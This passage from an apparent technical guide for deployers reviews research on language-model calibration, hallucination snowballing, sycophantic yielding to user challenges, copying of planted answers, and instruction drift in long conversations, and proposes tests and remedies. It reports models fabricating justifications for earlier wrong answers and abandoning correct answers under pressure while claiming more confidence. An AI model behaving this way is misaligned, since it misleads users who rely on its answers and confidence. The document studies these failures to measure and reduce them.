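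A threshold instruction such as "Answer if you are at least 75% likely to be right" fits these questions poorly because they may have no right answer to find. A deployer who expects such questions should specify a different reply for them, such as naming the missing detail, and test that reply separately.

### How the frontier and small-model results fit together

Kalai and colleagues found that frontier models abstain more as the stated threshold rises. Moon used the same wording and found that small open models do not. Moon also ran four of the small models on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and none abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75. The results probably differ because GPT-5 and the other three frontier models are far larger and reason before they answer. In three of the open families, the larger model responded more to the threshold when Moon supplied the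 probability.

Nobody has yet run the same prompts and questions across the full range of model sizes, so it isn't clear at what size the change happens or how much of it is due to reasoning. When Moon raised the threshold, the open models with 32 billion parameters responded as little as the small ones. RiskEval's flat results come from a mix of commercial and open models, some of them small, which all had to work out the threshold from a penalty.

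No tested prompt reliably made models follow a stated 75% threshold, which is the finding that matters most to a deployer. At that threshold, all four frontier models and all 12 small checkpoints scored below a model that always abstains. The frontier models adjusted in the right direction, but not enough. Some researchers have instead trained models to follow stated thresholds.

### Checking whether a model follows the threshold

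Prompt wording alone can make a model abstain more often, so one run with one threshold proves very little. The following checks need a few hundred questions with known answers and at least three thresholds, with only the numbers in the prompt changed.

| Check | Result if the model follows the threshold | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage at each threshold | Never rises as the threshold rises | Small checkpoints answered 76% at 0.5 and 81% at 0.9 |
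| Decisions on each question | A question declined at one threshold stays declined at every higher one | One checkpoint reversed on 40% of questions |
| Accuracy among answered questions | Above the threshold | Four frontier models were below 75% at a threshold of 0.75 |
| Forced guess after each abstention | Accuracy of the withheld guesses is below the threshold | A model that declines easy questions as well as hard ones |
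| Supplied probability | Answers above the threshold and abstains below it | Small checkpoints scored 0.037 out of 1 |

The deployer should also test a version of the prompt that says the model may abstain but gives no number. If it produces the same abstentions as the full rule, the number isn't affecting when the model abstains.

No single check is enough. A model that always abstains has perfectly consistent coverage, and a model that knows the subject very well can exceed 75% accuracy even if the threshold has no effect on its answers. Random sampling can also reverse a decision, so running the same threshold twice is useful for seeing how many decisions change by chance.

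Searching replies for "I don't know" would undercount abstentions. In Moon's runs without the "I abstain" line, 12.7% of replies declined in the first sentence, and another 7.7% contained neither a definite answer nor a statement that the model was abstaining. The search would miss this second group, which made up nearly all abstentions for three of the four model families.

An instruction may still be useful if the model fails these checks. A deployer can try several wordings, measure coverage and accuracy for each, and keep the one with an acceptable balance, whatever number it contains. That balance holds only for the model and the kind of questions tested. On harder questions, accuracy among answered questions can fall below the target with the same prompt.

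## Dealing with mistakes and pressure earlier in the conversation

Most of the tests so far ask a model one question with little text before it. In a conversation, the transcript also includes the model's earlier replies and the user's reactions to them. These can make a model less accurate or less honest. This problem is separate from instructions having less effect as a conversation gets longer.

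Earlier text in a conversation can lead a model to a wrong answer in three ways. The model may build on its own mistake. For example, it might write that a novelist was born in Lyon when she was born in Lille, then say two sentences later that she went to school in Lyon. It may also give in to the user, dropping a correct answer because someone wrote "That doesn't sound right to me." Or it may copy a pattern, choosing option B because the last three answers were B, even though it would choose C in a new conversation.

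### Building on its own mistake

The early evidence comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), in which Muru Zhang, Press and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime. The models tended to answer at once and justify the answer afterwards. A model that had wrongly said "no" would then list factors that the number doesn't have. The researchers called this effect snowballing. When they asked about such claims separately, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own mistakes and ChatGPT 67%. The models could often recognize that the factors were false, but they listed them because they had already committed to the answer "no".

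Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, also tested whether an early mistake leads to later ones, using questions about obscure facts. They put 200 SimpleQA questions to GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B, and kept 111 replies in which the model stated a wrong fact and then based at least one further claim on it. They cut each reply at the wrong fact, inserted the correct one and let the model continue. The share of replies with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

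Inserting a different wrong fact worked about as well as inserting the correct one. It left 60.8% of the continuations free of errors, compared with 54.6% for the correct fact, a difference well within chance. When the researchers asked the questions again with no earlier answer in the transcript, the models got only 2 of the 111 right. These two controls rule out the explanation that the correct fact let the models use knowledge they already had.

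The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. The researchers chose these replies for their follow-on errors, so almost any new continuation would probably have contained fewer. Sadi and colleagues accept that some of the later claims may have been independent fabrications rather than consequences of the first. Still, none of the 111 original replies included a correction.

Chakrabarti tried a more direct intervention on longer replies. For Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, the starting point is the disagreement between a model $M$ and a stronger model $O$ reading the same text. For each possible next token $x$, it is:

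$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x)$$

A high value means that the first model gives the token much more probability than the stronger one does. Averaged over the tokens the first model might write, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[\delta]\bigr)^2 + \text{Var}[\delta]$$

The variance is high when the models agree about most candidate tokens but disagree sharply about a few. Chakrabarti reduced it after the first unsupported claim by making those few tokens less likely, while keeping the average disagreement the same. This removed between 35% and 74% of the later unsupported claims in six open models. The method isn't a practical remedy, because anyone who can run the stronger model could use it to write the answer. Some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge, since that model influences which tokens are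 chosen.

In the same experiments, a model's uncertainty about its next token rose sharply at the first unsupported claim and then halved within one token. Chakrabarti also measured semantic entropy by sampling several versions of a claim and scoring how much their meanings differed. It was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a run. A check based on intrinsic confidence will therefore catch the first error more easily than the errors that follow it. If the check flags one claim, the claims after it need checking too, even if the model appears confident in them.

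### Carrying mistakes into later turns

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested whether hallucination gets worse from turn to turn. They wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After the tested model answered an opening question, a second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions. Outside programming, the tested model had to cite a source for its factual claims, and a judge model looked up the source, in full text where possible, to check that it existed and supported the claim. In programming, the judge looked for invented packages and functions.

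The questions are hard. Without web search, the average hallucination rate was 53.8% for GPT-5.2 in thinking mode and 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Search lowered these rates to 38.2% and 30.2%. The rate rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine, but fell in programming.

Fan and colleagues think the rise comes partly from models conditioning on their earlier mistakes. On the research questions, 34 of GPT-5.2's 166 wrong references from the first turn reappeared later, or 20%. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was 10 of 256, or 4%, and most of the other models were also below 10%. Models do repeat their wrong references, but other causes could explain much of the rise. One possible cause is that the questions change as the conversation goes on. Fan and colleagues attribute the fall in programming to conversations narrowing from "build X" to fixing one function. If follow-up questions in law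 become more specialised instead, the rate could rise without any influence from earlier errors.

Search also changes which errors stay in the transcript. On the research questions, search cut GPT-5.2's rate of wrong references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the sources the model cited still failed to support 51.6% of its claims. A user who checks only that a paper exists will miss those unsupported claims, and they will still be in the model's context at the next turn.

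*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of errors separately from that of length. The task is deliberately easy. The prompt lists words with a number for each, and at every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so a model didn't lose points for starting from a wrong total.

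With a fully correct history, three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of planted errors in the history increased. The conversations were equally long, so length alone can't explain the drop. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Their task tests bookkeeping rather than factual recall, so the results show the mechanism clearly but give little indication of how large the effect is in an ordinary conversation.

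Qwen3 models in thinking mode, however, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to those answers, possibly because reinforcement learning had trained them to solve the task instead of continuing the text. The software also removes their reasoning from earlier turns, which may weaken the influence of those turns.

### Whether larger models are more affected

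The sources seem to disagree about whether larger models are more reliable. Fan and colleagues found that more capable models hallucinate less, with average rates of 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models performed better with long, correct histories but were just as vulnerable to planted errors. Chakrabarti's title says reliability gets worse with size.

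Chakrabarti's figures for Qwen3 models with thinking switched off show how all this can be true. The last row of the table is the ratio of the two rates above it. The rates after an unsupported claim can be calculated from the other figures.

| Chance that the next claim is unsupported | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| After a supported claim | 74% | 29% |
| After an unsupported claim | about 80% | about 50% |
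| Ratio | 1.08 | 1.71 |

The larger model is more reliable in both situations, but an earlier mistake affects it more. Its reliability also falls more, in relative terms, over the course of a reply. The share of unsupported claims from Qwen3 32B rose from about 11% at the start to roughly 28% at the end, an increase of 153%. For the 0.6B model, it rose from 63% to roughly 72%, an increase of 14%. The claim that reliability scales inversely with model size rests on these relative increases, but the larger model's share of unsupported claims at the end was still far below the smaller model's at the start.

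Earlier mistakes may not explain all of the increase. Models may state the best-known facts about a subject first and more obscure ones later, and neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure detail. A deployer can still prefer the larger model, but should measure its errors late in a reply as well as at the start.

### Yielding to the user

Besides its own errors, a model may read errors made by the user. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three open models short factual questions, then challenged the answers whether or not they were right. The challenges included asking "Are you certain about that?", insulting the model and suggesting a different answer. Because the researchers picked the challenges at random, a challenge gave the model almost no evidence of whether it had made a mistake.

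ECE@T is the expected calibration error calculated separately for each turn. An average over the whole conversation could hide that a model is well calibrated at first but badly overconfident after a challenge. The table gives the scores for a set of trivia questions, calculated once with confidence from the answer's token probabilities and once with the confidence the model states.

| | Token, turn 1 | Token, turn 2 | Stated, turn 1 | Stated, turn 2 |
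|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

A single challenge to Llama's answer made every figure worse. Llama changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse, and its confidence didn't fall to match. In an average of 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose after the challenge, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. A user who asks "Are you sure?" and then trusts the more confident reply can therefore end up worse off.

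Real users probably challenge wrong answers more often than right ones, so a model that never changed its answers would also be a poor one. Zhang and colleagues also stopped each conversation once the model changed its answer, so scores from later turns cover only conversations in which the model had kept its answer until then.

A false statement can also enter the transcript without any pressure, for example in a document that the user pastes in. In a separate experiment, Sadi and colleagues planted falsehoods among unrelated true statements and questioned small models that had only been pretrained. Some of the models were built on attention, the mechanism behind most current chat models. In texts of 31 lines, all but the very smallest of these repeated the falsehood at least 93% of the time even when they knew the right answer. Mamba models, which combine information from the text differently,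 did so less often. But the prompt's worked examples told the models to answer only from the text, so they were partly following instructions when they repeated the falsehood. A deployer who writes "use only the documents provided" should expect a model to repeat false statements from those documents too.

### Copying what is already there

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) has the most varied evidence on copying. The researchers add a wrong answer to the transcript, either as the user's suggestion or as one or more earlier replies from the model, and then ask the question again without saying that the answer is wrong. The table shows accuracy on 43 problems about shapes and their positions.

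| | No planted answer | Two earlier wrong replies | User suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

The paper reports average falls of 37% and 39%, but these are relative falls, and the models differ greatly. When the transcript contained earlier wrong replies, GPT-4.1 lost almost two thirds of its accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost about 6%. Claude was less robust on controversial claims. It abandoned its usual position in 40% of replies when the opposite view was shown as its own earlier reply, the highest rate of the three models.

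Gemini's result also suggests that thinking can't be expected to fix every problem caused by earlier mistakes. The researchers allowed it up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, and it still lost 27 points after two wrong replies. It may matter that the transcript here already contains an answer to the question the model has to solve, whereas in the running-total test an old answer is never the answer to the current turn.

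Repeating a planted wrong answer lowered accuracy further. Nam and colleagues tested three small models and averaged each one's results over six sets of multiple-choice questions. Gemma 2 2B fell from 41% correct with no planted answer to 24% after one wrong reply and 16% after five. Qwen3 4B fell from 65% to 59% and then 49%. Doing well on a problem without the planted answer gave a model little protection, since its accuracy with and without the planted answer was only weakly related.

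The models were copying the planted answers, which the researchers had picked at random from the wrong options, and not just getting confused. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, a model that ignored the planted answer and chose among the wrong options at random would match it in a third of its errors. After ten planted replies, the seven small models matched it in 75% to 99% of their errors.

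Planted answers also distort measurements of confidence. For 50 of those questions, Nam and colleagues sampled 50 answers each and calculated their entropy, which is 2 bits if the answers are spread evenly over the four options and 0 if they all agree. Gemma 2 9B's entropy fell from 0.86 bits without planted answers to 0 after ten wrong ones. That complete agreement came from the transcript, not from the model's intrinsic confidence. Repeated samples are informative about a model's knowledge only if the transcript doesn't already contain the answer.

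Even harmless text has this effect. When the researchers put five copies of one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own replies to an open-ended question in the transcript, the number of different replies in 50 samples fell from about 49 to 8. This hurts people who want alternatives, even if the repeated reply was good.

### Asking the model to recheck, or to stand firm

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction. Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total at every turn, and recalculate it if necessary, before adding the next number. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step improved in the early turns, but the checks used so much text that the models ran out of room sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself. The result of a check also goes into the transcript, whether or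 not it is correct.

There is little evidence that instructions to resist pushback work. Zhang and colleagues tested a system prompt that warned the model about malicious users and told it to verify its own knowledge before replying. Over several rounds of challenges, the prompt preserved accuracy less well than two methods that use a measure of the model's confidence, one of which just adds the token-based confidence of each earlier answer to the conversation. The prompt may also have been poorly suited to polite doubt, which doesn't look malicious. A more specific rule, such as "change your answer only if the user gives new evidence", might do better, but it needs to be tested with challenges to both right and wrong answers.

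The other method, the researchers' own ConfChat, uses a small network called MTCal, which they trained to estimate from the model's activations how likely the current answer is to be right. With MTCal, calibration error after the first challenge was between 0.02 and 0.09 for every model and question set. The Brier score improved much less. For Llama on trivia, the score over all turns was 0.22 with token probabilities and 0.20 with MTCal, so MTCal's estimates probably still separate right answers from wrong ones only modestly.

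ConfChat uses these estimates while the model writes. For each of the five most probable next tokens $y$, it combines the model's probability $p(y)$ with the estimated confidence $c(y)$:

$$s(y) = 0.4\,p(y) + 0.6\,c(y)$$

From the second turn on, the method also adds the token scores from the model's first answer, so a challenge has to outweigh that answer instead of replacing it. Accuracy stayed fairly stable across turns. The method is slow, and it needs access to the model's activations, so customers of a closed commercial model can't use it.

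### Starting again

A fresh session removes both the old errors and the pressure. On the same shape problems, Nam and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 got 17% right with a planted answer and 46% in a clean transcript, which shows how much accuracy a fresh session can recover. The user has to leave the doubtful answer out of the new prompt, since "I think it is 12, but please check" plants it again.

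Starting a new conversation can't give a model knowledge it lacks. The models in Sadi and colleagues' experiment had a clean transcript when they got 109 of 111 questions wrong. A new conversation also loses everything useful in the old one, including corrections and details the user has given.

A deployer can get part of the benefit without ending the conversation by assessing each answer separately from it. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the token probabilities of the second-turn answers with only the original question as context. Llama's calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.26 when the whole conversation was included, and the two other models' calibration also improved. This works when the original question makes sense on its own. It doesn't stop the model from yielding, but it gives the software a better chance of detecting when that happens.

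### Editing the history

Developers can also edit the conversation history that the model reads. Sinha and colleagues' fully correct histories represent the best case, where every error has been found and fixed. Their simpler method kept only the most recent turns. This let Gemma 3 12B stay accurate for longer, and keeping fewer turns worked better. The method suits a running total because each step needs only the last total and the next number. In other conversations, it would delete older facts that the model still needs, such as an allergy the user mentioned twenty turns ago.

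Deleting a model's reasoning while keeping its answers can backfire as well. When Sinha and colleagues did this with models that reasoned only because the prompt asked them to, the models stopped reasoning altogether, probably because they copied the pattern of bare answers left in the transcript. The Qwen3 thinking models kept reasoning after the same deletion because their training had prepared them for it. Developers who remove old reasoning to save space should therefore check that the model still reasons on later turns.

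A bad correction can be harder to spot than the original error. In Sadi and colleagues' experiment, a wrong correction produced about as many clean continuations as the right one. An editor who judged the correction by whether the rest of the reply looked sound would often have approved a false answer, so each correction needs checking against a source.

### Training on planted errors

Nam and colleagues also trained three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to answer correctly despite wrong answers in the transcript, using reinforcement learning that rewards right answers. They report that, compared with the same training on clean transcripts, planting errors raised accuracy by 43% when the test transcript contained the model's own earlier mistakes and by 60% when it contained a user's mistakes.

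These are relative gains. In a simple average of the published results, accuracy rose from about 41% to 56% for the model's own mistakes, a relative gain closer to 38%, and from 33% to 52% for the user's. The gains were also uneven. Qwen3 4B, the strongest of the three models, gained about 20 points on questions about social situations but nothing on logical reasoning. The largest gain, from 14% to 92%, came from Qwen2.5 3B on school science questions with a wrong suggestion from the user. It had scored 72% there before any of this training, so much of the gain only undid damage from the ordinary version of the training.

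The training carried over to question sets the models had not practised on, which suggests that they did more than memorise answers. But it did not reliably help them correct themselves over several attempts. A model can learn to ignore a wrong answer in the transcript and still be unable to solve the problem. If the planted answer is always wrong, a model may also learn to avoid whatever the user suggests, so tests of this training should include cases where the user is right.

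## Keeping an instruction in force over a long conversation

A model instructed in its system prompt to say when it is unsure may do so in its first few replies and then gradually stop. Researchers call this instruction drift. It can happen even if the transcript contains no mistakes and the user never pushes back, but in practice it is hard to separate from the effects of mistakes and pushback.

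Researchers measure drift by keeping the system prompt fixed and asking the same test question at several points in the conversation. Ordinary early and late replies can't be compared for this purpose, because the user has asked different things. Each time, researchers ask the test question in a separate copy of the conversation, so the model never sees its earlier answers to it.

### Drift within eight rounds

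Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made one of the first systematic measurements of how well models keep following an instruction over a conversation, in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a model talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as to reply in French or to be joyful. They then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and had the model answer it. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, for example by the probability that it was in French.

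Li and colleagues wrote 100 system prompts of this kind, covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice replies and facts to remember. In 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its prompt, and GPT-3.5 drifted too. Llama also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only infer from the partner's messages. The researchers suggest that drift makes models more likely to hallucinate, but they did not test this.

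### The attention account

They proposed that drift happens because the model pays less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows. When a model writes a token, it gives a weight to every token before it. It does this in many parallel units called attention heads, and the weights in each head add up to 1. If $\alpha_i$ is the weight on token $i$ and the system prompt has $m$ tokens, the prompt's share of attention is:

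$$\pi = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i$$

If an attention head weighted all tokens equally, a 100-token prompt would get 10% of its attention in a 1,000-token transcript and 2.5% in a 4,000-token transcript. In the one Llama 2 7B head that the researchers examined, the prompt's share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next.

They explain the steps with a simplified mathematical model in which each token is an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the arrows for the system prompt lie in a narrow cone, so do the arrows for whatever the model writes next, and the prompt's share holds steady. The user's words point in other directions and widen the cone. The proof is a better guide to the direction of this effect than to its speed, because it guarantees that random user tokens fill the whole space only once there are about four times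 as many tokens as dimensions. For Llama 2 70B, that is over 32,000 tokens, eight times as many as the model can read.

The last step, from less attention to less obedience, is a hypothesis. The researchers say that their measurements show only that the two decline together. They tested the idea indirectly with a method called split-softmax, which raises the prompt's share from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights to make room:

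$$\alpha_i' = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,\alpha_i & \text{for tokens in the system prompt} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_i & \text{for all other tokens} \end{cases}$$

With $k = 0.5$, a prompt that had 4% of the attention gets 20%. Setting $k = 1$ changes nothing.

Every method the researchers tried reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test, so they compared the methods at equal losses of accuracy. Split-softmax kept Llama 2 70B following its system prompt at least as well as repeating the prompt did. Split-softmax worked better early in the conversation, while repetition worked better later. Split-softmax requires access to the model's internals. Its success shows that increasing a model's attention to a prompt can make the model follow it better, but drift could still have another cause.

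### The influence of earlier replies

If distance from the instruction causes drift, restating the instruction next to the latest question should largely prevent it. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) report results that test this in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*. They used 28 instructions that are easy to check, such as answering in bullet points or never using a certain word. They filled conversations with questions and answers, and either left the answers unchanged or rewrote them all to follow the instruction or to break it. The instruction appeared either once, in the first message, or in every user message, including the last. The table shows how often Llama 3 70B followed the instruction in its final reply.

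| Earlier replies | 10 turns, once | 10 turns, every message | 50 turns, once | 50 turns, every message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All follow the instruction | 83.2% | 91.8% | 77.5% | 85.4% |
| Left unchanged | 62.5% | 74.6% | 49.3% | 60.7% |
| All break the instruction | 58.9% | 75.7% | 16.1% | 31.4% |

After 50 turns, the earlier replies made a difference of 54 points even when the instruction was in the message the model was answering, so the difference can't be due to the instruction being far back in the conversation.

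The middle row also fits poorly with the attention account. Between 10 and 50 turns, compliance fell by 13 points when the instruction appeared once and by 14 when it appeared in every message. Gemma 2 27B lost 14 points either way. The unchanged answers probably broke many of the style instructions, since few people write trivia answers in bullet points, so longer conversations contained more bad examples. But bad examples aren't the whole explanation, because Gemma lost about 14 points even when every earlier reply had followed the instruction, and 9 when every message also restated it.

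Models can even pick up the rule from the replies alone. When all the earlier replies complied but no message contained the instruction, Llama 3 70B still followed it 59% of the time after 50 turns, compared with 35% after unchanged replies. (That 35% is mostly luck, because a model can easily avoid a forbidden word without being told to.)

Attention may still be part of the mechanism, since a model that attends less to the system prompt attends more to other text. What it copies then depends on the transcript, which would also explain why Llama 2 adopted its partner's instruction. But falling attention to old text doesn't fit all the evidence. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) cites earlier research in which models used the beginning and end of a long text well but neglected the middle, and a system prompt is at the beginning.

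Robinette and colleagues also tested recovery from a single lapse. They planted one rule-breaking reply in a compliant conversation, let the model write the next few replies, and then asked the final question. Gemma 2 27B complied 46% of the time on average. Repeating the instruction after each detected lapse raised this to 78%, and a method that reserves a fixed share of attention for the instruction raised it to 83%. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 79%" is the relative gain from 46% to 83%. Llama 3 70B complied 80% of the time without help, so repetition added only 4 points.

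The attention method lowered the smaller Gemma 7B's score from 57% to 41%, and stronger settings produced gibberish. *Instruction Following by Principled Attention Boosting of Large Language Models* warns that too much attention to an instruction can make a model neglect relevant context. That would be a serious side effect for an honesty instruction, because the context may contain the evidence the model needs.

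### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a steady level instead of growing for as long as the conversation lasts. At each turn, they compared a model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, which had the same goal and conversation. The divergence $D_t$ (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero when the two models' probabilities match. They then modelled its change from one turn to the next, which can be written with a reminder term $\delta_t$ as:

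$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t - \delta_t + \text{noise}$$

Here $a$ pushes the model away from the reference, and a negative $b$ pulls it back harder the further it has drifted. Without reminders, the two effects balance at $D^* = -a/b$.

Suppose $a = 6$, $b = -0.5$, and divergence starts at 4. The steady level is then 12. The table leaves out the noise.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
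| No reminder | 4 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| One reminder after turn 3, worth 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| A reminder after every turn, worth 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 7.9 |

The single reminder helps immediately, but most of its effect is gone two turns later. Only the repeated reminders lower the steady level, which drops from 12 to 8.

The experiments used two kinds of conversation. In one, models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for an increasingly personal style. In the other, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. Divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range in both. In the customer conversations, two reminders of the goal lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge model's ratings by 0.5 to 0.7 on a five-point scale.

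The evidence for a force pulling the model back is weaker. The fitted $b$ for Llama 3.1 70B was −1.05. At exactly −1, the next divergence doesn't depend on the current one, and each turn varies randomly around a fixed average. A high value would then usually be followed by a lower one even without such a force. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, $b$ was −2.44. Taken literally, this means a divergence 1 point above the steady level would be followed by one 1.4 points below it and then one 2.1 points above it, so the divergence would never settle. With reminders, the estimated steady level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the 8B model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model.

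The safer conclusion is that divergence did not keep growing over these short conversations. The model may still have followed its instructions poorly, because divergence can be steady but high.

### How often to remind the model, and what to write

*DIAL* (2026) tested how well Gemma 2 9B kept following a style instruction to work a given concept into its answers. The test used ten requests for each of 100 concepts, and two judge models scored the replies from 0 to 2. When the instruction appeared only in the first message, the score fell from 1.44 in the first reply to 0.64 in the second and 0.20 in the tenth. Without any instruction, it was 0.16. When every message restated the instruction, the score was still 1.27 in the tenth reply.

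A drop of more than half after one exchange is very fast for a gradual loss of attention. Because the instruction was in a user message, the model may have taken it to apply only to the first request. A system prompt, or the words "in every reply", might have lasted longer. The main method in *DIAL* uses a small trained network to adjust the model's activations at every token. With the instruction given once, this method kept the score at 0.69 in the tenth reply, about half the score achieved by restating the instruction.

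*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of reminders and includes the most recent models. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played a student with ADHD who talks to a friend about school. After every four turns, four judge models rated the latest messages on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54.

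The researchers either repeated the full description of the student or used a two-sentence reminder to stay in character. They did this on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved too far from its starting point. In another condition, a separate model looked at which symptoms had changed and wrote a specific correction.

| Reminder | First score | Last score | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
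| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, when drift appeared | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, when drift appeared | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, when drift appeared | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Every kind of reminder slowed the drift, but none stopped it. Sending reminders only after drift appeared had no clear benefit over sending them on a fixed schedule, and it usually led to more reminders. The full description worked somewhat better than the short reminder.

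The percentages cover only the decline after turn 8, because no reminder came earlier. Without reminders, the score fell by about 20 points in all, and the fitted slope implies that roughly 8 of those points were lost by turn 8. A deployer who expects drift this fast should start reminding the model within the first few turns.

The 87% probably overstates the benefit of specific corrections. The model that wrote them was given ratings for the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score, so its corrections could target exactly what the judges scored. Robinette and colleagues found much less benefit from being specific. Adding an explanation of what was wrong with the last reply to the repeated instruction raised Llama 3 70B's score by only 2 points and didn't raise Gemma 2 27B's.

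Their most detailed correction, which also included a rewritten reply, made Gemma 7B worse at avoiding forbidden words. They attribute this to the corrections repeating those words. Quoting a model's false claim in a correction might likewise lead the model to repeat it.

Leins and colleagues point out that the student's steady decline and the levelling off in the earlier study, which seem to contradict each other, come from measuring different things. They also note that a customer's goal keeps coming up in a conversation with a shop, while none of the friend's questions restated the student's character. If that is why the results differ, an honesty instruction is probably closer to the student's case, since users seldom remind a model to admit doubt.

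The instruction's position also matters, but perhaps less than what it asks for. In *The Compliance Gap*, compliance with the same instructions about how to carry out a task ranged from 26% when the instructions appeared in a tool's description to 65% when they were repeated. An instruction's content explained four times as much of the variation as its position. Software can also handle the repetition, as in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026), which describes a system that recognizes standing instructions and keeps them in a separate block at the start of the model's input. This sustained compliance as the topic changed.

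### What carries over to honesty

Most of these experiments concern personas, style or format, and none tests an instruction to be honest or to express uncertainty. Robinette and colleagues list factuality among the things their instructions don't cover. Their 50-turn conversations also contained only about 4,700 tokens, which is short for a current model.

The advice to restate the instruction probably applies to honesty and calibration instructions too, since it helped in almost every setting, but the speed of the drift will probably differ. Models lose an assigned character by returning to their usual behaviour, so an instruction should fade most when it asks for something unusual. Chat models rarely hedge by default, so an instruction to express doubt could fade a lot. An instruction not to lie may last longer in a model that is already mostly honest.

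An honesty instruction also differs from a format rule, such as always using bullet points, because it doesn't change every reply. A model told to admit doubt should still answer easy questions plainly, so after twenty of them its transcript looks like that of a model without the instruction. If models copy their earlier replies as strongly as Llama 3 70B did, the model could start answering plainly even when it is unsure, despite having followed the instruction until then. No result here tests this directly.

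Repeating an honesty instruction such as "say if you are unsure" before every question may make a model hedge even on questions it reliably answers correctly. Repeating an instruction to use bullet points doesn't carry this risk. A test of repeated honesty instructions should therefore count unnecessary hedges too.

### A four-arm test

A deployer who sees a model hedge less late in a conversation needs to know whether the instruction has faded or the earlier replies have changed the model's behaviour. Four versions of the same conversation can separate the two:

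| | Instruction in the system prompt only | Also restated in every user message |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral filler** | A | B |
| **History with errors** | C | D |

The neutral filler should contain no factual answers for the model to copy. Rewording emails would work. The other history should be equally long and contain firmly stated wrong answers to questions that the model gets right in a fresh conversation. Those questions should be about different subjects from the test questions, so that the model can copy the manner of the answers but not their content.

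The deployer asks each test question at the end of its own copy of the conversation. To choose the questions, the deployer first asks the model each question in a larger set about 20 times, each time in a new conversation, and keeps those with very consistent or very scattered answers. The score is the percentage of questions with scattered answers on which the model hedges or declines, minus the same percentage for questions with consistent answers. If a model hedges on 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, it scores 50. If restating the instruction raises those figures to 90% and 80%, the score drops to 10, although the model hedges much more.

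All four arms should run at a short length and a long one, such as 2 turns and 40, because restating an instruction can help from the start. For Llama 3 70B with unchanged replies, restating the instruction gained 12 points at 10 turns and 11 at 50. Someone who looked only at the longer conversations might have taken the whole gain as evidence that the instruction's effect had faded.

| Result in the long conversations | Likely cause | What to try |
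|---|---|---|
| A has fallen but B has not | The instruction fades with distance | Restate it |
| A and B have fallen equally | Length itself, or filler that isn't neutral | Shorten the history |
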